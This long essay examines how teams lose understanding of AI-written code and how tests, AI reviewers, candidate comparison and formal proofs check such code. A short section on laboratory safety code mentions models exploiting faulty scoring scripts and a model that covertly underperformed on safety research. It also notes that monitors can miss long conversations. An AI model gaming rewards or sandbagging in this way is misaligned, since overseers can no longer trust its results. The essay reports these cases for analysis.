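Programmers used to acquire the theory mainly by writing and reviewing code. Writing forces a person to make decisions, such as where the odd cents go, and to have some reason for each. Marty Lamb points out in Martian Software's *AI-Written Code Is Still Your Code. Are You OK With That?* that programmers never had to account separately for the effort of understanding code, because writing it largely forced them to understand it. Review then gave a second person some of that understanding. A developer who merges the highest-scoring candidate without reading it skips both the writing and the review.

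Anyone who accepts AI-written code without reading it has this problem, but selection adds another. If an agent writes a single version, its log may contain a reason for a design choice. When a script picks one of three versions, the chosen design is in the codebase because of its score. Suppose a new employee at the web shop asks why leftover cents go to the last item. The shop uses this rule because the program containing it ran slightly faster than one with a different rule, and nobody compared the rules themselves.

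Naur's argument also explains why the deleted candidates matter. He pointed out that we can call a program simple or well structured only by comparing it with other programs that could do the same thing. Normally these alternatives exist only in the programmer's mind. Generate-and-select development writes them out, which could make the choices in a design easier to see, but then throws them away. If the shop had kept the third candidate with a note on how it differed from the winner, the developer could have seen that her five tests did not specify how to handle odd cents. Storing it would have taken almost no space, although somebody would still have had to look at it.

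### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

Programmers have talked about technical debt since 1992, when Ward Cunningham compared shipping immature code to borrowing money. The team moves faster at first but works more slowly later. The newer terms extend this comparison to missing knowledge.

"Cognitive debt" seems to have come from outside programming. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) traces it to a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with and without ChatGPT. "Comprehension debt" appeared in a post by the programmer Jason Gorman on 30 September 2025. jduncan (2025) quotes his definition: "Comprehension debt occurs when teams produce code faster than they can understand it." On 8 October, Willison (2025) quoted the developer Simon Højberg on the "cognitive debt" of coding with language models. Margaret-Anne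 Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, first used "cognitive debt" herself that same month, according to LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026). Her February 2026 blog post made the term widely known.

Storey draws on Naur to describe cognitive debt as the loss of a team's shared theory. Her main example is a group of students building a product in one of her courses. By week seven or eight, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. They blamed messy code at first, but when Storey talked to them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system should work together.

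Storey doesn't say in her post that the students used AI, although the story has become a standard example of how AI affects understanding. She also allows that the code may have been messy, so we can't tell how much of the trouble came from each cause. Still, the case shows that a small team can stop understanding its own program within two months.

*Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines comprehension debt as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person genuinely understands. Osmani, an engineer who helps build a coding agent, says the gap grows without anyone deciding that it should. Senior engineers used to be able to review code faster than junior engineers could write it, but a junior engineer with an agent can produce code faster than a senior one can check it. Because the code is tidy and the tests pass, the reviewer approves it and moves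 on. After hundreds of such approvals, the team doesn't understand the system, even though it has formally reviewed it.

Osmani also explains why tests and specifications can't close the gap. Nobody writes a test to check that an item stays visible while the user drags it, because nobody imagines that it might turn transparent. When an agent changes a program's behaviour and updates hundreds of tests to match, the tests can't show whether those updates were right. A specification detailed enough to settle every question would be roughly as long and as hard to understand as the program.

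Technical debt and comprehension debt can occur separately. Three copies of the web shop's rounding code are technical debt, but they add no comprehension debt if every developer knows about them. A clean, well-organised tax module that an agent wrote and nobody has studied creates comprehension debt without technical debt. An agent could remove the technical debt in the rounding code by merging the three copies overnight, but this would add to the comprehension debt, because everyone who knew the old arrangement would have to learn the new one.

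Teams sometimes take on comprehension debt knowingly. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found teams that knew they didn't understand their working code and put off studying it to keep moving. Osmani, by contrast, thinks that comprehension debt builds up unnoticed, while technical debt is usually a conscious choice.

Some developers blame the loss of understanding on poor engineering. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Debt Revisited*, reports that Michael Würsch and others think clear specifications, thorough reviews and good documentation would prevent it. She agrees in principle, but says AI has changed the incentives, because even a disciplined team must now deliberately slow down for its understanding to keep pace.

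### A year of merging faster than reading

The amount of code that nobody on a team has studied can grow quickly. Suppose that four developers use agents to merge 10,000 new lines a week, and that nobody deletes any of them. Each developer studies code for five hours a week, at 200 lines an hour, and no two of them study the same lines. Together they study 4,000 lines a week, so the unstudied code grows by at least 6,000. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's internal product grew much faster, by around 45,000 lines a week.

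The team merges 10,000 new lines a week and studies 4,000, so the amount of unstudied code grows by 6,000 lines a week. After a working year of 50 weeks, the codebase has 500,000 new lines, and nobody has studied 300,000 of them. If merging then stopped, the team would need another 75 weeks to catch up.

People also forget code, leave the company, or find that an agent has rewritten what they knew. Suppose the team loses 1% of its understanding each week in these ways. If U is the number of lines it understands, then each week

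new U = 0.99 × U + 4,000

After 50 weeks the team understands about 158,000 lines instead of 200,000. It can never understand more than 400,000 lines at once, because at that level it loses 4,000 a week, as many as it studies. The codebase passes 400,000 lines in the 41st week. From then on, the team could never understand all of it, even if merging stopped.

The result looks much better if people need to understand only some of the code. If one line in five is critical, the team has to learn 2,000 new lines a week, which leaves it time to restudy 2,000 old ones. It can then keep up for about two years, until the critical code reaches 200,000 lines and the team loses its understanding of 2,000 lines a week. The team's choice of what to read therefore matters more than its reading speed, and choosing well requires some understanding of the whole system.

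Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) similarly argues that no single person has ever had to understand an entire system, as long as the team together understood enough to change it safely. Counting lines is also a crude way to measure lost understanding. According to *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), heavy AI users can have little comprehension debt if they check and explain what they accept, and a single critical component that nobody understands can create a lot of it.

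### Experiments on learning and fault-finding

The best-known experiment is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial supported by Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. All 52 then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

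According to Anthropic, the engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. The paper reports a slightly smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

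Scores in the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while two who had it write the code and then asked questions about the result averaged 86%. The groups are small, so these figures are only suggestive, and people who ask good questions may learn faster anyway.

The trial measured how well people learned a library within an hour, not how well a team knows its own system. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because writing a question for the assistant makes people think about the task.

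Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, addressed the question more directly by testing people on programs they had just produced. Their 35 participants ranged from students to professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with the help of a chat model, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted small faults in all three programs, such as a minus in place of a plus, and asked the participants to find them.

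| Program | Faults found | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a chat model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

A developer who writes a specification and merges the winner unread is in the same position as someone working with unseen code (the third row). After adjusting for experience and other differences, Oertel and colleagues estimated that finding a fault took 32.5 seconds in handwritten code, 41.6 seconds in code written with the chat model and 87.2 seconds in unseen code. The difference between the first two was barely statistically significant, but the disadvantage of unseen code was much larger and clearer.

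In the same experiment, the chat model saved about ten minutes of programming on average and added half a minute to fault-finding. That is worthwhile for a short function that somebody will debug once, even with the extra missed faults. However, the programs were only one method long, and several participants expected the difference to grow with the size of the task.

Other studies have had mixed results. In a study by Balepur and colleagues, described by Oertel and colleagues, 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent users scored substantially lower on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for. In another study, with 21 participants, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. None of these experiments followed a team over the months it would take for the theory of a real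 system to decay.

### Repairs and team knowledge

Most of the evidence from real projects comes from people describing their own work. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, studied 621 diaries that 207 students kept during software projects. Some students had committed code without knowing why it worked, and got stuck when they later had to change it. Experienced programmers report the same problem. Willison (2026) added whole features to some of his projects without reviewing the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he lost track of what the projects could do and found it harder to decide what to build next.

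*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mainly articles by practitioners. According to one of these sources, an incident that would have taken ten minutes to fix can take four hours to investigate when nobody understands the system. This is plausible and fits the laboratory results on unseen code, but the example is an illustration, not a record of an actual outage.

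The practitioners also disagree about whether a manager would see the loss of understanding. The same article predicts, without giving figures, that average repair times will lengthen as understanding declines. Osmani, who also gives no figures, wrote in March that the standard delivery measures, including the time to recover from a failure, hold steady as understanding declines.

*The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) cites industry data in which incidents per pull request tripled while many more pull requests went through without review. But larger changes and weaker testing could also cause more incidents, and incident counts don't measure how long repairs took. To show that lost understanding delays repair, researchers would have to compare repair times for similar faults in systems that people understand and systems that nobody has read, with the same tools and test quality. None of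 these studies does so, and the causal evidence is thin.

A team's understanding of its code has also become harder to measure, because the usual measures assume that people understand the code they wrote. One of them, the truck factor, is the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. An earlier study that Wheeler cites found a truck factor of two or less in about two thirds of 133 popular projects. When an agent writes a module and a person merges it, the records may still name that person as the author. Wheeler concludes that such measures are now meaningless, and predicts that teams with a high truck factor but little understanding of their code will have trouble resolving incidents.

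Wheeler offers no new data, and "meaningless" goes too far. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people understood code they had produced with a chat model much better than code they had never seen, so a manager could still have learned something from their names on it. Wheeler is probably right about code that people merged without reading. He suggests testing understanding directly, such as by asking developers to predict how the system will respond to a new input or to say where to make a given change. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues proposes a similar test, checking every three months whether two engineers can explain each file that changes often.

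### Compilers and libraries

Many developers reply that programmers have always relied on code they don't read. Hardly anyone inspects the machine instructions a compiler produces, and a typical application depends on libraries its developers have never opened. On this view, source code is becoming another layer people can safely ignore.

Osmani (2026) argues in *The Code Nobody Reads* that older code generators could be certified, whereas an AI agent doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. But even an agent that always returned the same program for the same request could return a wrong one.

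A more basic difference is that the source code a compiler receives already determines what the program must do. If the compiler works correctly, a programmer who understands the source understands the program's behavior in every respect that usually matters. A request in ordinary language leaves many decisions open. The discount specification omitted who gets the odd cents, so nobody could have learned the shop's rounding rule by reading it. Programmers who stopped reading machine code could still find such decisions in the source code, but a team that stops reading source code has nowhere to find them unless its specification is nearly as detailed as the program.

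Libraries are a better comparison, because people often use a library knowing only roughly what it does. But a popular library has maintainers who understand its design and many users who report its faults. If it fails, the web shop can ask the maintainers or switch to another library. The shop's own generated code has one user and no maintainer who understands it, so it is more like an abandoned library, which most teams would try to replace.

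The comparison justifies leaving some generated code unread. A function that sorts a list has a short, exact specification, and the shop could replace it in minutes. The case is much weaker for code that contains the shop's own decisions about prices, refunds and tax.

### A chip company without routine review

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes how Centaur, a designer of Intel-compatible processors, dropped routine review and still had very few defects. When Luu left in 2013, Centaur had about 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and about 1,000 machines that ran tests day and night. Roughly 80% of the machines generated new random tests. The rest reran tests that had once found a bug, and the full collection took three months to run. Designers asked for a review only when something seemed especially tricky. According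 to Luu, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

Luu estimates that typical software companies, which do rely on review, ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person. This is one engineer's recollection and rough guess, but even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, review is not the only way to reach high reliability. He estimates that testing took 55% of the company's effort. Luu says he has since used the same methods on every kind of software that people told him they wouldn't work for, and that they worked each time, so he doesn't accept that processors are a special case.

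Centaur is strong evidence that testing can replace review as a way of finding defects, but not that a company can do without understanding, because people designed its processors. When a test failed, one engineer knew that part of the design and another had spent years learning how such designs go wrong. A team that neither writes nor reviews its code loses both advantages unless it hires people to do what Centaur's test engineers did.

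Luu is comfortable shipping AI-written code that nobody has reviewed, but he doesn't think agents can yet run this kind of testing alone. The random tests they write find real bugs within minutes but still miss basic cases. When agents make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, he warns, "everything that's not constrained from degrading will rapidly degrade". He has recently tested software he doesn't understand, and expects his tests to have gaps as a result. So even without code review, somebody has to understand the system well enough to decide what to test.

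### Explanations on demand

Naur assumed that only people could hold the theory of a program. An agent can now read an unfamiliar codebase and answer questions about it, often within minutes. Willison (2026) relays a tip from another developer, who asks for every plan in two versions, a technical one for the agent and an entertaining essay for himself. If explanations are this easy to get, a team could ask for them only when it needs to understand something.

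Naur thought that a new team could never fully recover a program's theory from its documents, and advised it to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. Agents are a serious challenge to this view because they now routinely make sensible changes to programs whose authors they can't consult. They can also keep a complete record of their work, including options they considered and dropped, which human programmers rarely write down.

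An agent explaining finished code can describe what the code does but can only guess why somebody chose it. If the code was chosen because it ran fastest, there may be no design reason to find. An agent asked about the odd cents might say that giving them to the last item keeps the calculation simple, which is plausible but had no part in the decision. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues finds such confident inventions worse than an admission of ignorance. A team can avoid some of this by saving the agents' logs, the scores and the rejected candidates.

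People also need time to absorb explanations. Explanations would have to help the four developers in the example study 2.5 times as fast to keep up with 10,000 lines a week. If the developers forgot 1% of what they knew each week, they would also have to relearn 5,000 lines a week by the end of the first year, so they would have to study 3.75 times as fast.

Some teams skip the explanation. A participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* gives each bug to an AI, asks it for a fix and reruns the tests. According to the study, this bypasses the debt instead of reducing it, and makes the team more dependent on AI. The team may never notice a loss of understanding as long as the agent is available and can repair the faults. But if the agent misdiagnoses one, the team has to investigate it with no prior understanding of the code while customers wait.

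### Who answers for unread code

Two years ago Osmani told developers to review every line that an AI wrote. By September 2026 he thought that much code no longer needs a careful human reading, but that every change still needs some form of review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. He thinks how soon a team can stop reading code depends on how much effort it takes to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks miss. In an article quoted by Willison (2026), he and two colleagues write that whether a human read the code is an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong.

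This is a reasonable way to find defects, but Osmani also cites evidence that review had other purposes. In 2013, Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% were about defects. The others passed on knowledge, suggested better approaches or upheld the team's conventions. A team that relies on an automated reviewer could therefore end up knowing less than before, even if the reviewer finds every bug.

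An owner who hasn't read the code can accept the blame for a failure but may be unable to explain why it happened. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* examines this problem in StrongDM's factory, where nobody reads any code. The essay asks who would be liable if an access system failed because of an error that no person had seen. It gives the engineers who designed the process, the AI provider and the company that sold the product as possible answers, but doesn't choose between them.

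According to the essay, customers also have no way to judge such software. A seller can truthfully tell them that agents wrote the code, that other agents tested it, and that it scored above a threshold, but no standard defines a sufficient score. Sales contracts still contain disclaimers written for software that people had reviewed. The essay suggests that sellers could instead offer a warranty tied to the range of scenarios they have tested, which would at least give customers something to enforce, but says that nobody has done this.

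The essay's bleakest warning is that when unread software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. It cites no case of this happening, and an agent will often be able to find the fault. But suppose the web shop's overcharged customers complain and the tax office asks how the shop calculates its discounts. The shop can refund the money, and an agent can describe the code, but an employee still has to confirm that the description is right and that the shop intended the discount rule.

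A person can answer for a discount without understanding the compiler, because the discount rule is in the source code. At Centaur, a designer could explain a faulty circuit. When the shop relies on an agent's explanations, somebody has to be able to check them. The owner Osmani describes can check explanations only for the parts of the system they have studied.

### Training and safety code at AI laboratories

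AI laboratories use software to train their models, score the models' answers and watch for misbehaviour. Faults in this software can be hard to notice because they may look like good results. A model in training can raise its scores by exploiting a faulty scoring script, much as evolutionary searches have done. A monitor that skips very long conversations will raise fewer alarms, which looks the same as better behaviour.

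Engineers who understand the script might suspect it as soon as they see a surprising improvement. A laboratory without such people can't easily tell whether the model has changed or the measurement is wrong. It can ask an agent, but the agent may be the model under study or a closely related one. OpenAI found that one of its models covertly did worse work on some safety research, which is a specific reason to check such a model's explanation before accepting it. Shen and Tamkin make the general point that more capable AI will be harder to supervise if people become worse at understanding code.

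As an example of current practice, Osmani reports that nearly every change at his workplace gets an automated review. A person approves each merge and decides how closely to read it, with extra scrutiny for sensitive parts of the system. This keeps a person responsible, but the extra scrutiny depends on that person recognising which code is sensitive. A change to how a program stores its log files may look routine but matter a great deal if a safety monitor reads those files.

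## Stronger ways of checking candidates

If people read only part of the code, the checks have to cover the rest. In the probability argument, a stronger check has a lower f, the chance that a wrong program passes. Every method described here lowers f for some faults and leaves it close to 1 for others.

### Held-out tests

An agent that sees a test can write code that fits that test and little else. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, expose this overfitting. If a program passes 99% of the visible tests and 70% of equally difficult held-out ones, the 29-point gap is an estimate of how much it overfits. The NetHack port Xeophon showed such a drop, and StrongDM often stores its scenarios outside the codebase for this reason. Held-out tests take little work beyond writing them, but the agent can't use their error messages to make repairs.

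Held-out tests become less useful with reuse. Each time the developer uses their results to choose a version, her choice carries information about the tests, even if no agent ever sees one. Choosing one version out of ten conveys up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so ten such choices convey up to 33 bits.

Suppose a program passes 80% of all valid tests, including 80 of the 100 in the held-out set. In each round, an agent writes ten new versions. Each version changes the program's behaviour on a random tenth of all inputs, and the new behaviour is right 80% of the time, so no version is really better than the last. The developer runs all ten on the held-out tests and gives the highest-scoring one back to the agent for the next round.

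| Rounds of choosing | Held-out tests passed (approximate) | Share of all valid tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80% |
| 1 | 83 | 80% |
| 5 | 90 | 80% |
| 10 | 95 | 80% |

After ten rounds, the failure rate on the held-out tests is 5%, while the true rate is still 20%. The developer's choices guided the agent, so it overfitted to the held-out tests without seeing them.

A larger set of held-out tests stays reliable for more rounds of selection. With 10,000 tests, the same ten rounds would raise the score by less than two points. The developer can also keep a second set and run it only once, on the final version. In the example, the program would pass about 80% of those tests, which would show that its score on the first set was inflated. If she then uses that result to choose another version, the second set starts to become less reliable too.

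Even fresh held-out tests cover only what somebody thought to test. The web shop's developer could have written ten tests instead of five, hidden half of them, and still not tested the free gift. Held-out tests also reveal vulnerabilities only if some of them test security.

### Tests written by agents

Agents have made it much easier to write large numbers of tests. *Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (Leith, August 2026) compared the tests of three Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written all the code and tests for one, a tool called Extractor, over several weeks. People wrote most of the tests for the other two, Django and the data-analysis library Pandas.

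Leith first undid the code change that came with each test and ran the test again. A useful test should then fail, and 96.6% of Claude's did, compared with 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for Pandas. Leith then planted small faults in the changed code, such as a reversed comparison. Claude's tests caught 53% of them, Django's 48% and Pandas's 45%. These figures are for individual tests, and other tests may catch a fault that one misses. When Leith ran whole test suites against faults planted throughout the code, Extractor's suite caught 58.8%, and the suite for a similarly sized part of Django caught 58.3%.

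AI graders also checked the design of the tests and found critical flaws in 2.0% of Claude's, 1.5% of Django's and 0.3% of Pandas's. One of Claude's tests was meant to check that a search prefers an exact match to a partial one, but the test data contained only one item, so the test still passed without the exact-match code. In Quay, a third-party project, 10.3% of the tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical flaws, compared with 3.7% of those by later models.

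*SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026), a study from the previous month, seems to point the other way. It reports that agents writing tests avoid complicated logic and stop too early. In one example, an agent said it had "generated and verified" tests for a Java class, but the tests ran only 31% of the class's branches.

The researchers then had two small models write tests for 80 complex Java classes. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's tests covered 50.5% of the lines and Claude Haiku 4.5's covered 84.3%. The researchers added a supervising program that measured coverage after each run, then had the agent continue, directed it to particular gaps, or stopped it. This raised coverage to 82.8% for Flash-Lite and 90.3% for Haiku, at average costs of $0.69 and $1.14 per class. Simply running Flash-Lite eight times raised its coverage to 77.3%, so most of its improvement came from making it continue.

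The two findings are compatible because Leith mostly measured how good the existing tests were, while Gu and colleagues measured how much code the tests left out. The studies also used different models and languages, and Leith expects Claude to be especially good at Python. Early stopping is at least easy to detect, because standard tools list every line that no test has run.

### One model for both code and tests

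Leith's experiments measure whether a test detects a change in the code, not whether the original code was correct. If the agent has misread the request, as probably happened often in Cuadron and Gupta's study, it may write a test that passes only when the code gives the wrong result. That test may then reliably fail after any later change, including one that corrects the code.

Suppose that 10% of an agent's programs are wrong, and that 60% of the wrong ones come from misreading the request. The agent also writes the tests, which repeat every misreading but catch 90% of the other faults. In 1,000 programs, the tests accept 900 correct ones, 60 with misreadings and 4 with other faults, so 6.6% of the accepted programs are wrong. If the tests caught 99% of the other faults, the share would fall only to 6.3%. An independent set of tests that caught 90% of all wrong programs would reduce the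 share to 1.1%.

A developer can make the tests more independent by having a second agent, preferably one from another company, write them from the specification without seeing the code. She can also work out a few expected results herself. This is tedious, but it is one of the few ways to catch a misreading of the specification that every model shares.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) offers some support for using another company's model. In its experiments, one model answered, a reviewer accepted or rejected the answer, and the first model revised what was rejected. When the model reviewed its own work, it flagged the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. Only a reviewer from a different model family improved accuracy significantly, with one useful repair for every 2.3 rejections,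 compared with one for every 6.6 in self-review.

### Comparing candidates

Generate-and-select development produces several programs for the same task, so a developer can also check the candidates against one another. A script generates thousands of inputs and runs every candidate on each. When two candidates give different results, either at least one is wrong or the specification allows both. The developer doesn't need to work out the correct outputs in advance, which is otherwise one of the most laborious parts of testing.

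If the web shop had done this, it would soon have found that its second and third candidates assigned the leftover cents differently, and the developer could have decided herself who gets them. She might also have noticed, among the differences, a free gift priced at minus one cent.

A script can also check rules that must hold for every input. The shop's specification has two such rules, that the parts add up exactly to the discount and that no price falls below zero. If one random basket in 100 has a leftover cent and ends with a free item, 500 baskets would have a 99% chance of including at least one such case, and the second candidate would have failed on it. The script has to include prices of zero, but generators often try extreme values by default.

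One version of the comparison method prompts a model with several rewordings of the same request and flags the resulting programs if their outputs differ. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) reports that this method caught 75% of wrong programs on the short HumanEval exercises and wrongly flagged 8.6% of correct ones. At those rates, passing the check would multiply the odds that a program is correct by about 3.7 (0.914/0.25).

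Rajan also points out that comparing outputs misses vulnerabilities such as SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. All the candidates may have this flaw and still return the same results. Comparing outputs doesn't detect poorly structured code either.

### Programs that fail together

Comparison works best if the candidates make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran all the programs on a million random inputs.

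Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Students working separately had found the same cases difficult.

Comparing programs' outputs can reveal that something is wrong even when they all fail on the same input, because their wrong answers may differ. The fault stays hidden only if every candidate gives the same wrong answer. Language models often make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, random wrong answers would have matched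 a third of the time.

There is similar evidence for code. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to review 265 code changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities. The four best models each missed about a quarter of them. If those misses had been independent, all four would have missed only about one of the 265 (0.25⁴ × 265 ≈ 1). Even combined, the eight models missed 23 vulnerabilities.

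Candidates from several companies' models are probably still better than candidates from a single model, because Rahman and colleagues found that one model's attempts at a task were often all insecure. But agreement among five models is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent opinions.

### Review by AI

An AI reviewer reads a code change, usually with access to the rest of the project, and either lists problems or decides whether to accept the change. Unlike a test, it can flag problems in code that has never failed, such as a missing security check or a confusing function. Its value in generate-and-select development depends mainly on how well it judges programs that have already passed the tests.

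In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang tested reviewers that could run code and write their own tests. The reviewers judged 90 patches to Django that had all passed the official tests. The researchers used stronger tests and their own rules to classify 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected two of the 35 correct ones, at an average cost of 12 cents per review.

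At these rates, the reviewer's acceptance multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 2.1. On the hard task in the probability argument, where 17% of accepted programs were correct, adding this reviewer would raise the share to 30%. That is a good return for 12 cents, but most accepted programs would still be wrong.

Asking the same model again is unlikely to help much, since the verdict never changed when the researchers repeated 20 of the high-effort reviews. More effort did help, as the model accepted 37 of the wrong patches at low effort and 25 at high effort. The true detection rate may be somewhat higher, because some of the 55 patches may meet the problem reports.

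The model had also probably seen many of the official repairs in training. Reviews in which it seemed to rely on that memory accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% for the others, though some of this difference could be because the patches in those reviews were harder. All three researchers concluded that no setting was a strong gate against wrong patches. Two of them work at a company that uses AI review to decide which code to merge, so they had no obvious reason to understate its value.

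Reviewers find more faults when they can list several suspicions instead of giving a single verdict. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents reviewed 1,000 changes to open-source projects that had introduced bugs which people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5's first five comments included the known bug for 71.9% of the changes, compared with 47.7% for the best model available in February. Each review cost about three dollars.

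This figure shows only how many bugs the agent found. The study did not measure false alarms, so it doesn't show how often a serious-sounding comment is wrong. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and somebody or something has to decide which ones matter. *CR-Bench-v2* shows why usefulness and detection need to be measured separately. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) judged 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third.

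False alarms can be a serious problem, especially when candidates are resampled. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that older models often rejected correct programs when judging them against a specification, and that more elaborate instructions made this worse.

AI reviewers are weaker when a change depends on knowledge of the whole system. When Yang, He and colleagues tried their agents on 800 changes from two large private codebases, detection fell by up to 25.5 percentage points. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Larger changes were also harder to review. Human reviewers were better than the agents at finding maintainability problems, while the agents were better at finding severe bugs.

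In the vulnerability study, the eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly. Such a report can still help an engineer who investigates, but an agent that repairs the reported problem may leave the real one in place. OpenAI's specialized security tool lowered detection by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing, while Anthropic's raised detection by 7.7 points at a higher cost.

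### Proof

A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property on every possible input. An agent writes the program, a precise statement of the property and a proof, all in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the proof. The agent can find the proof by any method, including blind guessing, because the kernel rejects any invalid step.

If the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof, f is effectively zero for the stated property, and the formula p / (p + (1 − p)f) equals 1 for any p above zero. On the hard task, where only 2% of programs are correct, 50 attempts would produce a correct program 64% of the time and fail visibly the rest of the time. Failing to prove a correct program still wastes an attempt, but it no longer makes the accepted programs less trustworthy. Proof therefore removes the main danger of resampling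 for any property that somebody can state exactly.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, shows how far people can rely on a proof they haven't read. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take one person more than 40 working years to read at 200 lines an hour. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

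Mathematicians could know that the theorem is true without reading the 17 million lines, as long as they confirmed that the statement at the end was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof didn't assume anything it shouldn't. This is a manageable amount of reading, because the statement takes only a few lines and Lean can list every assumption a proof uses.

A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his computer checks confirmed it too. A person could read this shorter proof in about ten weeks. It didn't make the theorem more certain, but it gives mathematicians a much better chance of learning why the theorem is true. A software team could likewise accept a long program because of its proof, then have agents look for a shorter one that satisfies the same statement and is easier to study.

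Software specifications are harder to get right than the statement of a famous theorem. The web shop could ask for a proof that its discount parts add up exactly and that no price falls below zero. The shop would then never have merged the second candidate, because no agent could prove this false claim about it. No agent could prove the claim for any other program either, because the two rules contradict each other when a customer has a discount of 20.00 and a basket worth 15.00. The developer would learn from the failed proof that her specification needs another condition, which none of her five tests revealed.

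After adding the condition, the shop could get its proof, but the proof would still not cover who gets the leftover cents, how long the function takes or whether anybody can follow the code.

### Faults outside the proof

Proofs can leave parts of real software uncovered. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, July 2026) reports tests of Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote for a small language. Axon's central parts have proofs in Lean that the compiled program behaves like the original. These proofs do not cover the parser (which reads the source text), the printers (which write programs out as text), or a mathematical model of the computer's instructions.

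Rinard had an agent generate random sequences of instructions and run each on both the model and a real chip. Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect. In one case, the model put negative decimal numbers in the wrong order. The proofs were valid, but they described a machine that differed from the real one. The agent repaired five defects for about $19, and the next 4,600 sequences exposed none.

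Another test printed random programs as text and gave it to Axon's parser. All 13.8 million programs failed, apparently because nobody had tried the printer and parser together. The test passed on 18 million new programs after four small repairs costing about $5.

The components covered by a check fared better. To speed up a program, Axon rewrites it and produces a certificate, a small proof that the new version behaves like the old one. A verified checker rejects the change if the certificate is invalid. In one case, Axon assigned two values to the same storage location, so one would have overwritten the other. The checker rejected the rewrite, so the fault could not produce a wrong program, and Axon kept the slower but correct version.

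Rinard also checked whether the agent had gamed the tests, since it had written Axon using only a small set of benchmark programs as a guide. A modest number of repairs removed every failure the random tests had found, whereas a compiler built to fit the benchmarks would probably have kept failing on new programs, however many individual faults the agent repaired. Rinard also examined the repairs, which looked general, and found no sign of gaming. This is good evidence for one compiler, but compilers are unusually well understood, and their correct behaviour is easier to specify than that of most business software.

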